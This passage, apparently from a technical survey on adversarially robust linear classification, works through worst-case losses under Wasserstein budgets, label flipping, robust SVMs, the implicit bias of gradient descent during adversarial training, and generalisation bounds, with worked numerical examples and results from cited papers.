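| 50% | 1 | 0.364 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.453 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.495 |

The rise approaches 0.5 because the logistic loss is almost a straight line with steepness 1 at very negative margins, and nearly all of a long journey takes place there. No distribution attains 0.5, but some come as close to it as one likes. None can exceed it, since a move of length d raises the loss by at most d||w||_*. If inputs can take any value and labels stay fixed, the largest average loss, or more precisely the limit that it approaches, is therefore

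(1/N) Σ_i L(m_i) + ρ||w||_*,

where L is either the hinge or the logistic loss.

The same argument works from any starting margin, so the result holds whether or not the data are separable. In the single-feature example with w = 2, an average budget of ρ = 0.25 can create hinge loss, although the corresponding shared budget of 0.5 could not. The attacker moves a small part of one example's mass far beyond the boundary, and the average loss approaches 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

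Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, obtained the norm penalty for logistic regression by letting the cost of changing a label grow without limit. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, made that cost infinite from the start and proved that robustness equals a norm penalty for both the hinge and logistic losses. The 2017 paper by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues covers any loss that is a convex function of the margin with bounded slope.

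Their proofs replace the limit on distance with a term subtracted from the attacker's loss, equal to s for each unit of distance that a unit of mass travels. If s is at least ||w||_*, no move raises the loss by more than the amount subtracted, so the attacker leaves every example where it is. If s is lower, the attacker can gain without limit by moving mass ever further. By a duality theorem, the worst-case average loss equals the smallest value, over all s ≥ 0, of ρs plus the average of the attacker's best loss after the subtraction. The smallest s that keeps this finite is ||w||_*, which gives the penalty ρ||w||_*.

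Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also prove that the worst case under a shared budget never exceeds the worst case under the corresponding average budget. The two are equal if, for every w, at least one example lies where the loss is steepest. The hinge loss on non-separable data satisfies this condition, but the logistic loss never does. They say that no efficient method is known for computing the shared-budget worst case when the condition fails. For unrestricted inputs and the two losses here, however, applying the whole budget to the example with the smallest margin gives the worst case. The training problem is also convex, because its objective is the maximum of N convex functions, one for each example the attacker might choose.

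The penalty's exactness depends on inputs that no real attacker or instrument could produce. Moving 1% of an example by 50 units makes sense as a calculation about distributions, but pixel values cannot move that far. If no input in the table above can move by more than 2, the best attack moves 25% of the third example by 2, and the total loss rises by 0.401 instead of 0.5. With such limits, the penalty is in general only an upper bound. For the hinge loss, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a convex programme that computes the exact worst case over a convex set of inputs. They describe the problem as intractable for logistic regression on a bounded set, but cite a decomposition algorithm by Luo and Mehrotra that can still handle it.

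### When labels can change

The ordinary norm penalty is based on the assumption that every recorded label is correct. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider this untenable in most applications, so their 2015 model also lets the attacker flip labels. Flipping the label of a unit of probability mass counts the same as moving that mass a distance τ.

For the logistic loss, flipping a label changes the margin from m to -m and raises the loss by exactly m. The attacker therefore gains m/τ per unit of budget from a flip, compared with at most ||w||_* from moving the input. Flipping is better when the geometric margin m/||w||_* exceeds τ. The best examples to flip are those classified correctly with the largest margins, whereas an attacker who can only move inputs prefers those with the smallest margins.

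With the same three examples and a total budget of 0.5, the best target for a flip is the first example, with margin 3. The effect depends on τ:

- At τ = 4, flipping gains only 0.75 per unit of budget, so the attacker moves inputs instead and the total loss rises by 0.5.
- At τ = 2, the attacker flips 25% of the first example and the loss rises by 0.75.
- At τ = 1, the attacker flips 50% of it and the loss rises by 1.5.

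The training objective becomes

minimise over w, b and s ≥ ||w||_*: ρs + (1/N) Σ_i [log(1 + exp(-m_i)) + max(0, m_i - τs)].

Unlike the norm penalty or an individual budget, the last term penalises margins that are too large. As τ grows, the term vanishes, s falls to ||w||_* and the problem becomes ordinary regularised logistic regression. For the hinge loss, the programme has the same structure, but flipping the label of an example with margin m ≥ 1 raises its loss by 1 + m.

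The 2015 paper compares three versions of logistic regression: unregularised, with a norm penalty, and with changeable labels at τ = 1. The figures are test accuracies averaged over 100 random trials. The MNIST tasks used 1,000 training images per trial.

| Data set | Unregularised | Norm penalty | Changeable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 84.8% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| Thoracic surgery | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
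| Breast cancer | 94.4% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 93.7% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, 5 or 6 | 94.9% | 95.7% | 96.7% |

The version with changeable labels was the most accurate on all six tasks, by 0.3 to 1 percentage points over the norm penalty. On the three medical and radar data sets, these gains were smaller than the standard deviation between trials. The method improved the worst predictions more, lowering the average of the largest logistic losses by 4% to 43% compared with the norm penalty. The tests used unaltered inputs, so they don't measure how well the method resists attacks.

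### Random perturbations chosen by an adversary

An adversary can also choose a probability distribution over perturbations for each example instead of a single worst perturbation. In *A Simple Geometric Interpretation of SVM Using Stochastic Adversaries*, Livni, Crammer and Globerson (2012) show that, for two classes, training against such an adversary is equivalent to training an SVM and gives the SVM's regularisation parameter a natural interpretation.

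A random perturbation can produce a penalty for the same reason an average budget can. Suppose the adversary may choose any distribution of δ_i whose average size is at most ε. Moving the input very far with a small probability raises the expected hinge loss by almost ε||w||_*, whatever the margin. But the Gaussian noise that Ginodi used raises the expected loss by less than the penalty, because it cannot combine a small average size with rare, very large moves.

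Livni and colleagues find that, with several classes, the equivalent penalty is the largest l2 norm among the classes' weight vectors. Multiclass SVMs commonly use the Frobenius norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. If three classes have weight vectors of lengths 3, 1 and 1, the largest norm is 3 and the Frobenius norm is about 3.3. Shortening either shorter vector lowers only the Frobenius norm. In their experiments, penalizing the largest norm was competitive with penalizing the Frobenius norm.

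### Combining individual and average budgets

A classifier may face two separate problems: attacks on new inputs and a shortage of training data. In *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) give each input a budget of ε against attacks and add an average budget of ρ because the training set only approximates the true distribution. They were responding to evidence that adversarially trained models overfit more severely than ordinary ones.

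The robust logistic loss is convex, and its steepness with respect to the input is at most ||w||_*, so the earlier argument about moving a little mass a long way applies to it unchanged. With fixed labels, the combined objective is

(1/N) Σ_i log(1 + exp(-m_i + ε||w||_*)) + ρ||w||_*.

The norm inside the loss represents the attack, and the norm outside it represents uncertainty about the distribution. In the three-example case with ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5/3, the total loss is 1.866 + 0.5 = 2.366.

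Increasing ε would not have the same effect. Selvi and colleagues point out that an individual budget does not account for uncertainty about labels, and that the radius needed to cover the sampling error is typically too large. Their model allows labels to change, subject to a penalty.

They also use a second data set, such as synthetic data or data from another period, to make the average budget less pessimistic. They consider only distributions that are close to both data sets, which requires an estimate of how far the second source is from the true distribution. This version of the problem is NP-hard, so they solve a convex approximation, and they report that the approximation outperforms the benchmark methods on standard data sets.

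Individual and average budgets are also the two ends of a family. A Wasserstein distance of order p limits the p-th power mean of the distances that mass travels. Order 1 limits the average distance, order 2 the root mean square, and infinite order the largest distance, which is an individual budget. For linear regression with the squared loss, Stefansson and colleagues prove that every order from 2 upwards amounts to giving each of the n examples its own radius t_i, subject to the joint limit that the p-th power mean of the radii is at most ρ. At order 2, the worst-case average loss is

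(√(average squared residual) + ρ||w||_*)².

Minimising this worst-case loss is equivalent to minimising the root-mean-square residual plus a norm penalty. With an l1 penalty, this is the square-root Lasso. The attacker assigns larger radii to examples with larger residuals. With residuals of 0 and 4, ||w||_* = 1 and ρ = 1, the attacker uses the whole budget on the second example, and the worst-case average loss is 14.7, compared with 13 when each example has its own budget of 1.

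The worst-case squared loss is infinite below order 2. At order 1, moving a share q of the mass by a distance ρ/q adds roughly q(ρ||w||_*/q)² to the loss, which grows without limit as q shrinks. The hinge and logistic losses avoid this because they grow only linearly as the margin falls.

The final table compares each worst-case loss with the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty. For a shared budget, the penalty is c||w||_*, added to the total loss. For an individual budget it is ε||w||_*, and for an average budget it is ρ||w||_*, both added to the average loss. Inputs can take any value unless otherwise noted.

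| Budget | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, non-separable data | Exact | Upper bound, too high by less than 0.69 in total |
| Shared, separable data | Upper bound, with the same solutions if c exceeds D | Upper bound |
| Average, fixed labels | Exact | Exact |
| Average, fixed labels, inputs with a limited range | Upper bound | Upper bound |
| Average, changeable labels | Lower bound | Lower bound |
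| Individual | Upper bound, exact where every margin is at most 1 | Upper bound |
| Individual and average together, fixed labels | Neither: robust hinge loss plus ρ\|\|w\|\|_* | Neither: robust logistic loss plus ρ\|\|w\|\|_* |

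## Separable data: the robust maximum margin and what gradient descent finds

Data are robustly separable when one linear classifier labels every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation. On such data, many classifiers reach zero robust hinge loss, so the SVM solution depends on the penalty. Robust logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, so the classifier it produces depends on the training algorithm.

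### The hard-margin robust SVM

Requiring every robust margin to be at least 1 gives the hard-margin robust SVM:

minimise ½||w||_2² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) - ε||w||_* ≥ 1 for every i.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) define the robust SVM this way, without an intercept, in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. As with the ordinary SVM, an equivalent problem is to find the robust maximum-margin direction, which is the w of l2 length 1 whose smallest robust margin is largest.

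Let γ be the largest geometric margin, measured in the attack norm, that any linear classifier achieves on its nearest training example (the quantity called D under shared budgets). If a classifier's smallest geometric margin is d, its smallest robust margin is ||w||_*(d - ε). The constraints therefore have a solution exactly when ε < γ.

### When robustness leaves the direction unchanged

Suppose the SVM minimises ||w||_*, the same norm that appears in the robust constraints, as it does for an l2 attack and the usual l2 objective. If ε < γ, the robust and standard SVM solutions have the same direction, and the largest achievable margin falls from γ to γ - ε.

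1. Fix ||w||_* = 1. Each example's margin is then its geometric margin, and its robust margin is the geometric margin minus ε.
2. The amount subtracted is the same for every example and every classifier, so it does not change which classifier has the largest smallest margin. That classifier's smallest margin was γ and is now γ - ε.
3. To bring the smallest margin up to 1, the standard solution needs ||w||_* = 1/γ and the robust solution needs ||w||_* = 1/(γ - ε). The robust w and b are therefore the standard ones multiplied by γ/(γ - ε), which leaves the boundary where it was.

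In the earlier data set with one example at 1 and one at -1, γ is 1, so this factor is 1/(1 - ε), which is also the smallest weight at which the robust hinge loss is zero.

Against an l2 attack, the ordinary hard-margin SVM already has the most robust boundary the training data allow, so robust training can only rescale its weights and bias.

### When the norms differ

Step 2 fails if the attack is l-infinity but the objective is still the l2 norm. Among weight vectors of l2 length 1, the attack subtracts ε from the margin when only one weight is nonzero and ε√d when all d weights are equal in magnitude. Robustness therefore favours uneven weights, which can change the direction.

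A small example in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* has two inputs, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1, and an l-infinity radius of 1/4. The classifier has no intercept. With an intercept b, the problem would be trivial, because w = 0 and any positive b would label both inputs correctly.

Without an attack, the first input is the harder one. The unit vector that gives it the largest score points in its direction, (2, 1)/√5, or about (0.89, 0.45). This vector gives the second input a higher score, so it is the l2 maximum-margin direction.

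With the attack, the robust margins for non-negative weights are

- w₁/2 + w₂/4 - (w₁ + w₂)/4 = w₁/4 for the first input, and
- w₁/2 + w₂/2 - (w₁ + w₂)/4 = (w₁ + w₂)/4 for the second.

The second weight no longer helps the first input, because the attack can cancel the second feature's contribution. A negative w₂ would lower both margins. The best unit vector is therefore (1, 0), with a robust margin of 1/4.

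The next table extends the example to other radii.

| ε | Robust maximum-margin direction | Its smallest robust margin | Smallest robust margin of (2, 1)/√5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| 0.1 | (0.94, 0.35) | 0.427 | 0.425 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.224 |
| 0.45 | (1, 0) | 0.050 | -0.045 |

At ε = 1/4, the standard direction still classifies both inputs robustly, and its robust margin is only a tenth below the maximum. It fails once ε passes 5/12, while the robust direction works up to ε = 1/2.

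The directions in the table follow a rule that *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves for a single example under an l-infinity attack. Any feature whose absolute value is at most ε gets a weight of zero, and each remaining weight is proportional to how much its feature exceeds ε. At ε = 0.1, the first input's features exceed ε by 0.4 and 0.15, and the weights have the same ratio.

Li and colleagues describe the general case as a mixed-norm margin. For some constant k that depends on ε, the robust SVM has the same direction as the solution of

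minimise ||w||_2 + k||w||_* subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

The l2 norm comes from the SVM's objective, and the dual norm comes from the attack. As ε approaches γ, the solution approaches the classifier with the largest margin in the attack norm. In the two-point example, that classifier is (1, 0), and the robust SVM reaches it at ε = 1/4, halfway to γ.

### Why unpenalised logistic regression finds the SVM direction

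Logistic regression without a penalty has no l2 norm in its objective, unlike the SVM, but on separable data gradient descent leads it to the same direction. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the weights w grow without limit while w/||w||_2 converges to the l2 maximum-margin direction. This tendency of an algorithm to select one of many solutions that fit the data equally well is called its implicit bias.

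This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once all the margins are large, an example with margin m has a weight of about exp(-m) in the gradient. Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 1.5 per unit length of w. At length 10, the first example's weight is about 150 times the second's, and at length 20, about 22,000 times. Almost the whole gradient then comes from the examples nearest to the boundary, so the weight vector becomes nearly a positive combination of those examples, which is the optimality condition of the hard-margin SVM.

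The same exponential makes the process slow. If w has length s and points in the best direction, each step of size η adds roughly ηγ exp(-γs) to the length, so the length grows like log(t)/γ with the number of steps t. The part of w that points in other directions usually stays bounded, so the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.05 takes exp(20) steps, or about 500 million.

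### Robust training under an l2 attack

Li and colleagues analyse gradient descent on the worst-case exponential loss. The exponential loss, exp(-m), has the same tail as the logistic loss. For an l2 attack with ε < γ, they prove that the direction of the weight vector converges to the l2 maximum-margin direction, as in standard training. The two limits agree because, by the rescaling result, the robust and standard SVMs share that direction.

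Perturbing the inputs makes the weights grow faster. It reduces the nearest examples' margin per unit of weight length from γ to γ - ε, so the loss stays steep for longer. After t steps, the length of the weights is roughly log(t)/(γ - ε) instead of log(t)/γ. With a fixed radius of ε = 0.95γ, the weights are about twenty times longer, but their growth is still logarithmic.

To get a faster rate, Li and colleagues choose the radius based on the planned number of steps T, so that γ - ε shrinks in proportion to √(log T / T). The length then reaches order √T, and the error in the direction falls like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/log T. Reaching an error of 0.05 now takes about 400 steps, again ignoring constants and the dependence on the number of examples. The loss on unperturbed data falls almost as fast as exp(-√T), compared with 1/T for standard training.

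This choice of radius requires a good estimate of γ before training, although the purpose of training is to find the maximum-margin classifier. For T = 10,000, √(log T / T) is about 0.03, so the radius would have to be that close to γ without exceeding it. The 1/√T rate is more useful for explaining why adversarial training can speed up margin maximisation than for choosing a radius in practice.

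Li and colleagues tested a perturbation radius of 0.95γ on four points in the plane, whose maximum-margin direction is (0, 1). Over 25,000 steps, robust gradient descent lowered the loss on the unperturbed data far faster than standard gradient descent and approached (0, 1) much sooner, even though its step size was a tenth as large.

Other attack norms change the limit direction. Li and colleagues prove that when ε < γ, gradient descent on the robust loss converges to the direction of the hard-margin robust SVM, which maximizes the mixed-norm margin. They also show that after t steps, one minus the cosine of the angle to this direction is at most of order 1/log t. The margin involves two norms because the attack norm appears in the loss and gradient descent introduces the l2 norm.

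### Polynomial and exponential numbers of steps

A user may care more about reaching a given margin than about finding the exact maximum-margin direction. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) count the steps needed for a classifier to reach a geometric margin of at least ε on every training example, for l2 attacks and inputs of length at most 1.

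The simplest case is a robust version of the perceptron, an early algorithm that updates w only when it misclassifies an example. The robust version adds yx - εw/||w||_2 to w whenever the robust margin is zero or less. Let u be the l2 maximum-margin direction. Two observations give an upper bound on the number of updates k.

1. Each change raises w·u by at least γ - ε, because yx·u is at least γ and the second term takes away at most ε. After k changes, w·u is at least k(γ - ε).
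2. Each change raises ||w||_2² by at most (1 + ε)², because the added vector has length at most 1 + ε and does not point in the direction of w. After k changes, ||w||_2 is at most √k(1 + ε).

Since w·u cannot exceed ||w||_2, k is at most ((1 + ε)/(γ - ε))². With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the algorithm stops after at most 196 changes.

For robust logistic regression, Charles and colleagues show that the robust loss after t steps falls like (log t)²/t, whereas general theory for convex functions with corners guarantees only a rate of 1/√t. The number of steps needed to reach a margin of ε is therefore at most polynomial in 1/(γ - ε) and the number of examples. A similar bound holds with high probability when each step uses a single random example.

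Standard gradient descent can take exponentially many steps to reach a given margin. In the paper's example, the only input is (1, 0), with label +1, and training starts from w = (0, c). The second weight stays at c because its gradient is always zero, while the first grows only like log t. To reach a geometric margin of ε, the first weight must be cε/√(1 - ε²), which takes about exp(cε/√(1 - ε²)) steps. The paper gives a larger bound, exp(c/(1 - ε)), which the example does not support, but both are exponential in c. For c = 10, ε = 0.9 and a step size of 1, standard training needs roughly 900 million steps. Robust training needs 13, because training against the attack also shrinks the second weight.

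The comparison depends on the poor starting point. From w = 0, standard gradient descent would find the best direction in this example in its first step.

Training on adversarial examples does not by itself guarantee that a learner reaches a large margin quickly. Charles and colleagues also consider a learner that stores every adversarial example so far and, in each round, picks any classifier that labels all of them and the original data correctly. With just two training points in d dimensions, unlucky picks can keep the margin small for exponentially many rounds in d. This happens because high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the adversarial examples for one poor direction rule out few of the others.

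Their experiments used synthetic points with γ = 1 and two classes of iris flowers with γ ≈ 1.22. Robust training with radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 quickly reached a margin equal to the radius and then slowed down. It also lowered the ordinary training loss faster than standard training did, although it was minimising a different function.

### When the radius exceeds the margin

If ε > γ, no linear classifier labels every perturbed example correctly, so the hard-margin robust SVM has no solution. The loss-based versions still have solutions. Li and colleagues prove that in this case the robust exponential loss has a finite minimiser, which also minimises the ordinary exponential loss plus a norm penalty.

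The equivalence follows from a property of the exponential. Because exp(-m + ε||w||_*) is exp(ε||w||_*) times exp(-m), the norm factors out of the sum, and the logarithm of the total robust loss is

log Σ_i exp(-m_i) + ε||w||_*.

Setting the gradient to zero gives the same condition as for a penalised average loss whose penalty constant is ε times the average of exp(-m_i) at the solution. This constant is unknown until training ends, as is the budget that corresponds to a squared-norm penalty. The logistic loss does not factorise in this way, and its robust solution generally differs from every penalised one.

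A model with one feature and no intercept shows how the solutions change with the radius. Positive examples at 1 and 3 give γ = 1 and an average input of 2.

| Radius | Robust SVM without a penalty | Robust logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | Any w of at least 2 | w grows without limit |
| ε = 1.5 | w = 0.67 | w ≈ 0.91 |
| ε ≥ 2 | w = 0 | w = 0 |

At ε = 1.5, an attacker can push the example at 1 across the boundary but not the one at 3. A larger w raises the loss on the first and lowers it on the second, and the two effects balance at a finite weight. The range of radii with a finite, non-zero solution can be empty. In the two-point example, both γ and the l-infinity norm of the average input equal 1/2, so the logistic weights switch directly from growing without limit to being zero as ε passes 1/2.

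### Constant step sizes under an l-infinity attack

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* notes that the theorem of Li and colleagues for general attack norms requires a step size that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of features, far below anything practitioners use. The newer paper proves that, on robustly separable data, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the robust maximum-margin direction for l-infinity attacks. The distance to that direction falls at a rate of ln ln t / ln t, which improves on the earlier 1/√(ln t).

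The two-point example shows that no better general rate is possible. Both weights are positive after the first step and stay positive. The worst-case inputs are then (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), so the first example changes only w₁ and the second changes both weights.

1. The robust margin of the first input is w₁/4, so its gradient weight is about exp(-w₁/4). A quantity that grows at a rate of exp(-w₁/4) grows logarithmically, which gives w₁ ≈ 4 ln t.
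2. The robust margin of the second input is (w₁ + w₂)/4, so its gradient weight is about exp(-w₂/4)/t. Summing 1/t over the steps gives ln t, and hence w₂ ≈ 4 ln ln t.

The ratio w₂/w₁ tends to zero, as it should, but slowly, at a rate of about ln ln t / ln t. Counting only these leading terms, it is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. In an ordinary problem, the unwanted part of w would stay bounded. Here that part, w₂, keeps growing because the second input also lies exactly on the robust margin when w = (1, 0), although the robust SVM gives that input no weight.

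The results for the loss are worse. In standard logistic regression on separable data, large steps can make the loss rise at first, but after some point it only falls. A step size proportional to the number of steps T brings it down to about 1/T². *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves that robust training has neither guarantee. For any l-infinity radius ε below 2 and any T above 64/ε, there is a robustly separable data set on which the robust loss after T steps exceeds a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. On the same data set, the loss rises infinitely often.

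The data set contains a single positive example:

x = (2, 1/q, ..., 1/q), with q = 4T² and q² copies of the small feature.

The small features are weaker than the attack, so the classifier with the largest robust margin, 2 - ε, puts weight only on the first feature. Gradient descent from w = 0 also puts weight on the small ones.

1. At w = 0, the norm has a corner and the algorithm applies no perturbation. The first step therefore gives every small feature a slightly positive weight.
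2. The attack now reverses the sign of each small feature, from 1/q to 1/q - ε. The next step pushes each small weight down by an amount nearly proportional to ε, far past zero.
3. With the weights negative, the attack changes direction and the following step pushes them up again. The weights keep jumping across zero instead of settling there.

Each jump is small, but there are many features. With ε = 1 and T = 100, there are 1.6 billion small features of size 1/40,000. After one step of size η, the first feature adds η to the robust margin and the small ones together subtract about 20,000η. The second step makes the sum far more negative. A step size of 10⁻¹⁰ would keep the oscillation harmless, but 100 such steps would raise the first weight to at most 10⁻⁸ and leave the loss close to its starting value of 0.69.

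The oscillation never ends, because the small weights are stable only at exactly zero, and gradient steps almost never land there. The jumps shrink as the steps shrink, and the robust loss tends to zero in the long run, but it continues to rise on some steps.

This construction shows that no single bound covers all robustly separable data sets. It is consistent with the convergence theorem, under which the loss on any one data set falls at about 1/t, with a constant that can be very large. The data set is extreme, and the proved lower limit on the loss, ln(1 + ε/192), is only about 0.005 at ε = 1, although the loss is much higher at the two kinds of step size just described. The difficulty comes from combining plain gradient steps with the corners of the l1 norm. If a method held the small weights at exactly zero, the problem would reduce to an easy one with a single feature.

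### Faster methods

The weights grow slowly because the gradient shrinks, so one remedy is to divide each step by the size of the gradient or the loss. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Nacson and colleagues that normalised gradient descent on clean data finds the maximum-margin direction about as fast as Li's tuned robust training. Normalised gradient descent needs no estimate of γ.

Wang, Hu and colleagues extended this line of work to robust training in a 2025 article in *Mathematical Programming*. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* reports that the article derives faster rates of robust margin maximisation for methods other than gradient descent, but that its analysis does not extend to l-infinity attacks. Convergence under l-infinity attacks is the slowest known for any attack norm.

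### An optimiser that does not suit the attack

Reaching the robust maximum-margin direction quickly is useful only if that direction classifies new data well. Gradient descent uses the l2 norm to measure length, and Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that l2 can be the wrong choice under an l-infinity attack.

They study steepest descent, a family of algorithms that each take the step that lowers the loss most for its size, measured in a chosen norm. The l2 norm gives gradient descent, and the l1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. They prove that steepest descent converges to the solution with the smallest chosen norm among those that classify the training data robustly, provided the data are robustly separable, the loss is exponential and the steps are infinitesimally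 small.

Under an l-infinity attack, coordinate descent therefore minimises the l1 norm, which is also the norm in the attack term. By the rescaling result, it finds the same direction for every ε below γ. In the two-point example, coordinate descent would find (1, 0) even without an attack, while the direction that gradient descent finds moves from (2, 1)/√5 towards (1, 0) only as ε increases.

Both algorithms robustly classify every training example by the end of training, so any difference between them appears only on new inputs. As an extreme case, suppose the first feature always equals the label, 99 other features are independently +0.5 or -0.5 at random, and training uses a single example with ε = 0.3.

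- Coordinate descent puts all its weight on the first feature. Its robust margin is 0.7 per unit of weight on every new input, so its robust error is zero.
- Gradient descent gives the first feature a weight in proportion to 0.7 and each random feature one in proportion to 0.2, following the rule for a single example. On new inputs without an attack, it is right about 76% of the time. The l1 norm of the weights is 20.5, so the attack subtracts 6.15 from an average margin of 0.7, and nearly every prediction is wrong.

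Tsilivis and colleagues measured this effect on Gaussian data using the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. They trained linear classifiers on training sets of various sizes, with and without l-infinity perturbations. Gradient descent and coordinate descent had similar gaps without perturbations, but gradient descent had a larger gap with them.

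Changing how the classifier parameterizes its weights had a similar benefit. In a diagonal linear network, each weight is the difference of two squared parameters, w_j = u_j² - v_j². The network can represent the same linear classifiers, but gradient descent on u and v changes a weight faster when its parameters are already large. Training therefore tends to produce a few large weights, and in the experiment the network had a smaller gap than gradient descent on w itself.

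An l1 geometry is not always best against an l-infinity attack. Tsilivis and colleagues compared upper bounds on the robust error of l1 and l2 solutions when the true weights and the inputs are sparse (mostly zeros) or dense.

| True weights | Inputs | Expected with almost no attack | Expected as ε grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Sparse | Similar | l1 better |
| Sparse | Dense | l1 better | l1 better |
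| Dense | Sparse | l2 better | l2 better |
| Dense | Dense | Similar | Similar |

In the first row, the two algorithms differ only under attack, so comparing them on clean data would not reveal the difference. In the third row, matching the optimiser to the attack norm would be a mistake. Proving these expectations would require a lower bound on the error in each case, but Tsilivis and colleagues report simulations on synthetic data that agree with them. They also found evidence, in image classification with neural networks, that the choice of algorithm matters more as the perturbations get larger.

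## How well robust linear classifiers generalise

Robust training minimises a worst-case loss on the training examples, but users care about errors on new ones. Xu and colleagues relate this loss to those errors by treating each new example as a perturbed copy of a training example. They use this idea to prove that SVMs with a suitable kernel are consistent, meaning that their error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows. They conclude that robustness is the reason regularised SVMs generalise well.

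### Test examples as perturbed training examples

Suppose that N training examples and N test examples come from the same distribution, with inputs in a bounded region. For a fixed distance c, the proof pairs test examples with training examples that have the same label and whose inputs are at most c away in the l2 norm, using each example at most once.

1. A paired test example is its partner after a perturbation of size at most c. Its hinge loss is therefore at most the partner's hinge loss plus c||w||_2.
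2. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the same quantity limits the number of errors on paired test examples.
3. Nothing limits the loss on unpaired test examples in this way, so the proof counts them all as errors.

If u is the unpaired share of the test examples, the test error is at most

u + c||w||_2 + (1/N) Σ_i max(0, 1 - m_i).

The last two terms are the training objective of an SVM with a norm penalty. Step 1 uses only the half of the equivalence theorem that holds for any data, so the bound also holds for separable data.

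To show that u tends to zero, the proof divides the input region into cubes with sides of length c/√d, where d is the number of features. Two points in the same cube are at most c apart. As N grows, the numbers of training and test examples with each label become nearly equal in each cube, so almost every test example can be paired with a training example that has the same label and lies in the same cube. Consistency follows if c shrinks slowly enough as N grows and the kernel is rich enough to approximate any continuous boundary.

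The argument's weakness is that the number of cubes grows exponentially with d. In the table, inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and c = 0.5. Each small cube counts twice, once per label. The proof gives an upper bound on the probability that at least 10% of the test examples stay unpaired, and the last column shows the value of N at which this bound first drops below 1.

| Features | Cubes per axis | Cubes, counted once per label | Examples needed |
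|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 18 | About 10,500 |
| 10 | 7 | 560 million | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 20 | 2.5 × 10¹³⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹³³ |

For data spread over the whole cube, the argument would fail even with a better way of counting. Two random points in the 100-dimensional cube are typically about 4 apart, so a realistic training set would contain almost no partners within 0.5. Setting c = 4 would provide partners but make the penalty term eight times as large. Real data may lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, in which case far fewer cubes matter.

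Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) remark in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that Xu and colleagues give no finite-sample guarantees. The probability bound behind the table is technically a finite-sample guarantee, but it is useless beyond a few dimensions.

Xu and colleagues support their claim with a kernel that treats two inputs as similar only if they are identical. An SVM with this kernel can fit the training set perfectly, yet it gives every new input the same label, so its test error stays at 50%. The example shows that an SVM can fail when small changes to the input have large effects, but not that robustness explains why SVMs succeed with hundreds of features and a few thousand examples. Bounds based on the size of the weights explain this success better, because they need not depend on the number of features.

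### Complexity bounds and the choice of norm

The gap between training and test performance can be much larger under attack. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a neural network whose robust accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour images, was about 96% on the training images and 47% on the test images. They study how much of this difficulty already appears in linear classifiers.

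Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. Each training example x_i gets a random sign σ_i, equal to +1 or -1 with equal probability. The complexity is the maximum of (1/N) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) over all functions f in the class, averaged over all choices of signs. If it is small, training and test losses are close for every function in the class at once.

For robust classification, the robust margin takes the place of the score. Without an intercept, its average product with the random signs has two parts:

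(1/N) Σ_i σ_i y_i(w·x_i) - ε||w||_* × (1/N) Σ_i σ_i.

The first part gives the ordinary complexity. The second contains the average of N random signs, which is typically about 1/√N in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. When it is negative, weight vectors with a large dual norm match the random signs better. The attack therefore adds at most

ε × (largest ||w||_* in the class) / (2√N).

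Suppose the class contains all weight vectors whose l_p norm is at most W. Under an l-infinity attack, the dual norm is l1, which can be as large as W√d when p = 2 but is at most W when p = 1. Yin and colleagues proved the result for l-infinity attacks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended it to every l_r attack, for which the largest dual norm is W times max(d^(1 - 1/r - 1/p), 1).

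| Attack norm | Weights limited in l1 | Weights limited in l2 | Weights limited in l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| l2 | 1 | 1 | √d |
| l-infinity | 1 | √d | d |

Both papers also prove lower bounds of the same order, so a sharper proof could not remove the factors of √d and d from the complexity. Awasthi and colleagues recommend penalising a norm for which the factor is 1, and l1 is the only such norm for an l-infinity attack.

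An example shows how large the terms are. Take 60,000 training examples with 784 features, inputs of l2 length at most 10, weights of l2 length at most 1 and an l-infinity radius of 0.1. With probability at least 95%, the robust error on new inputs is at most the average ramp loss (the hinge loss capped at 1) of the robust margins in training, plus three terms:

- 2 × 10/√60,000 = 0.082 for the ordinary complexity,
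- 0.1 × √784/√60,000 = 0.011 for the attack, and
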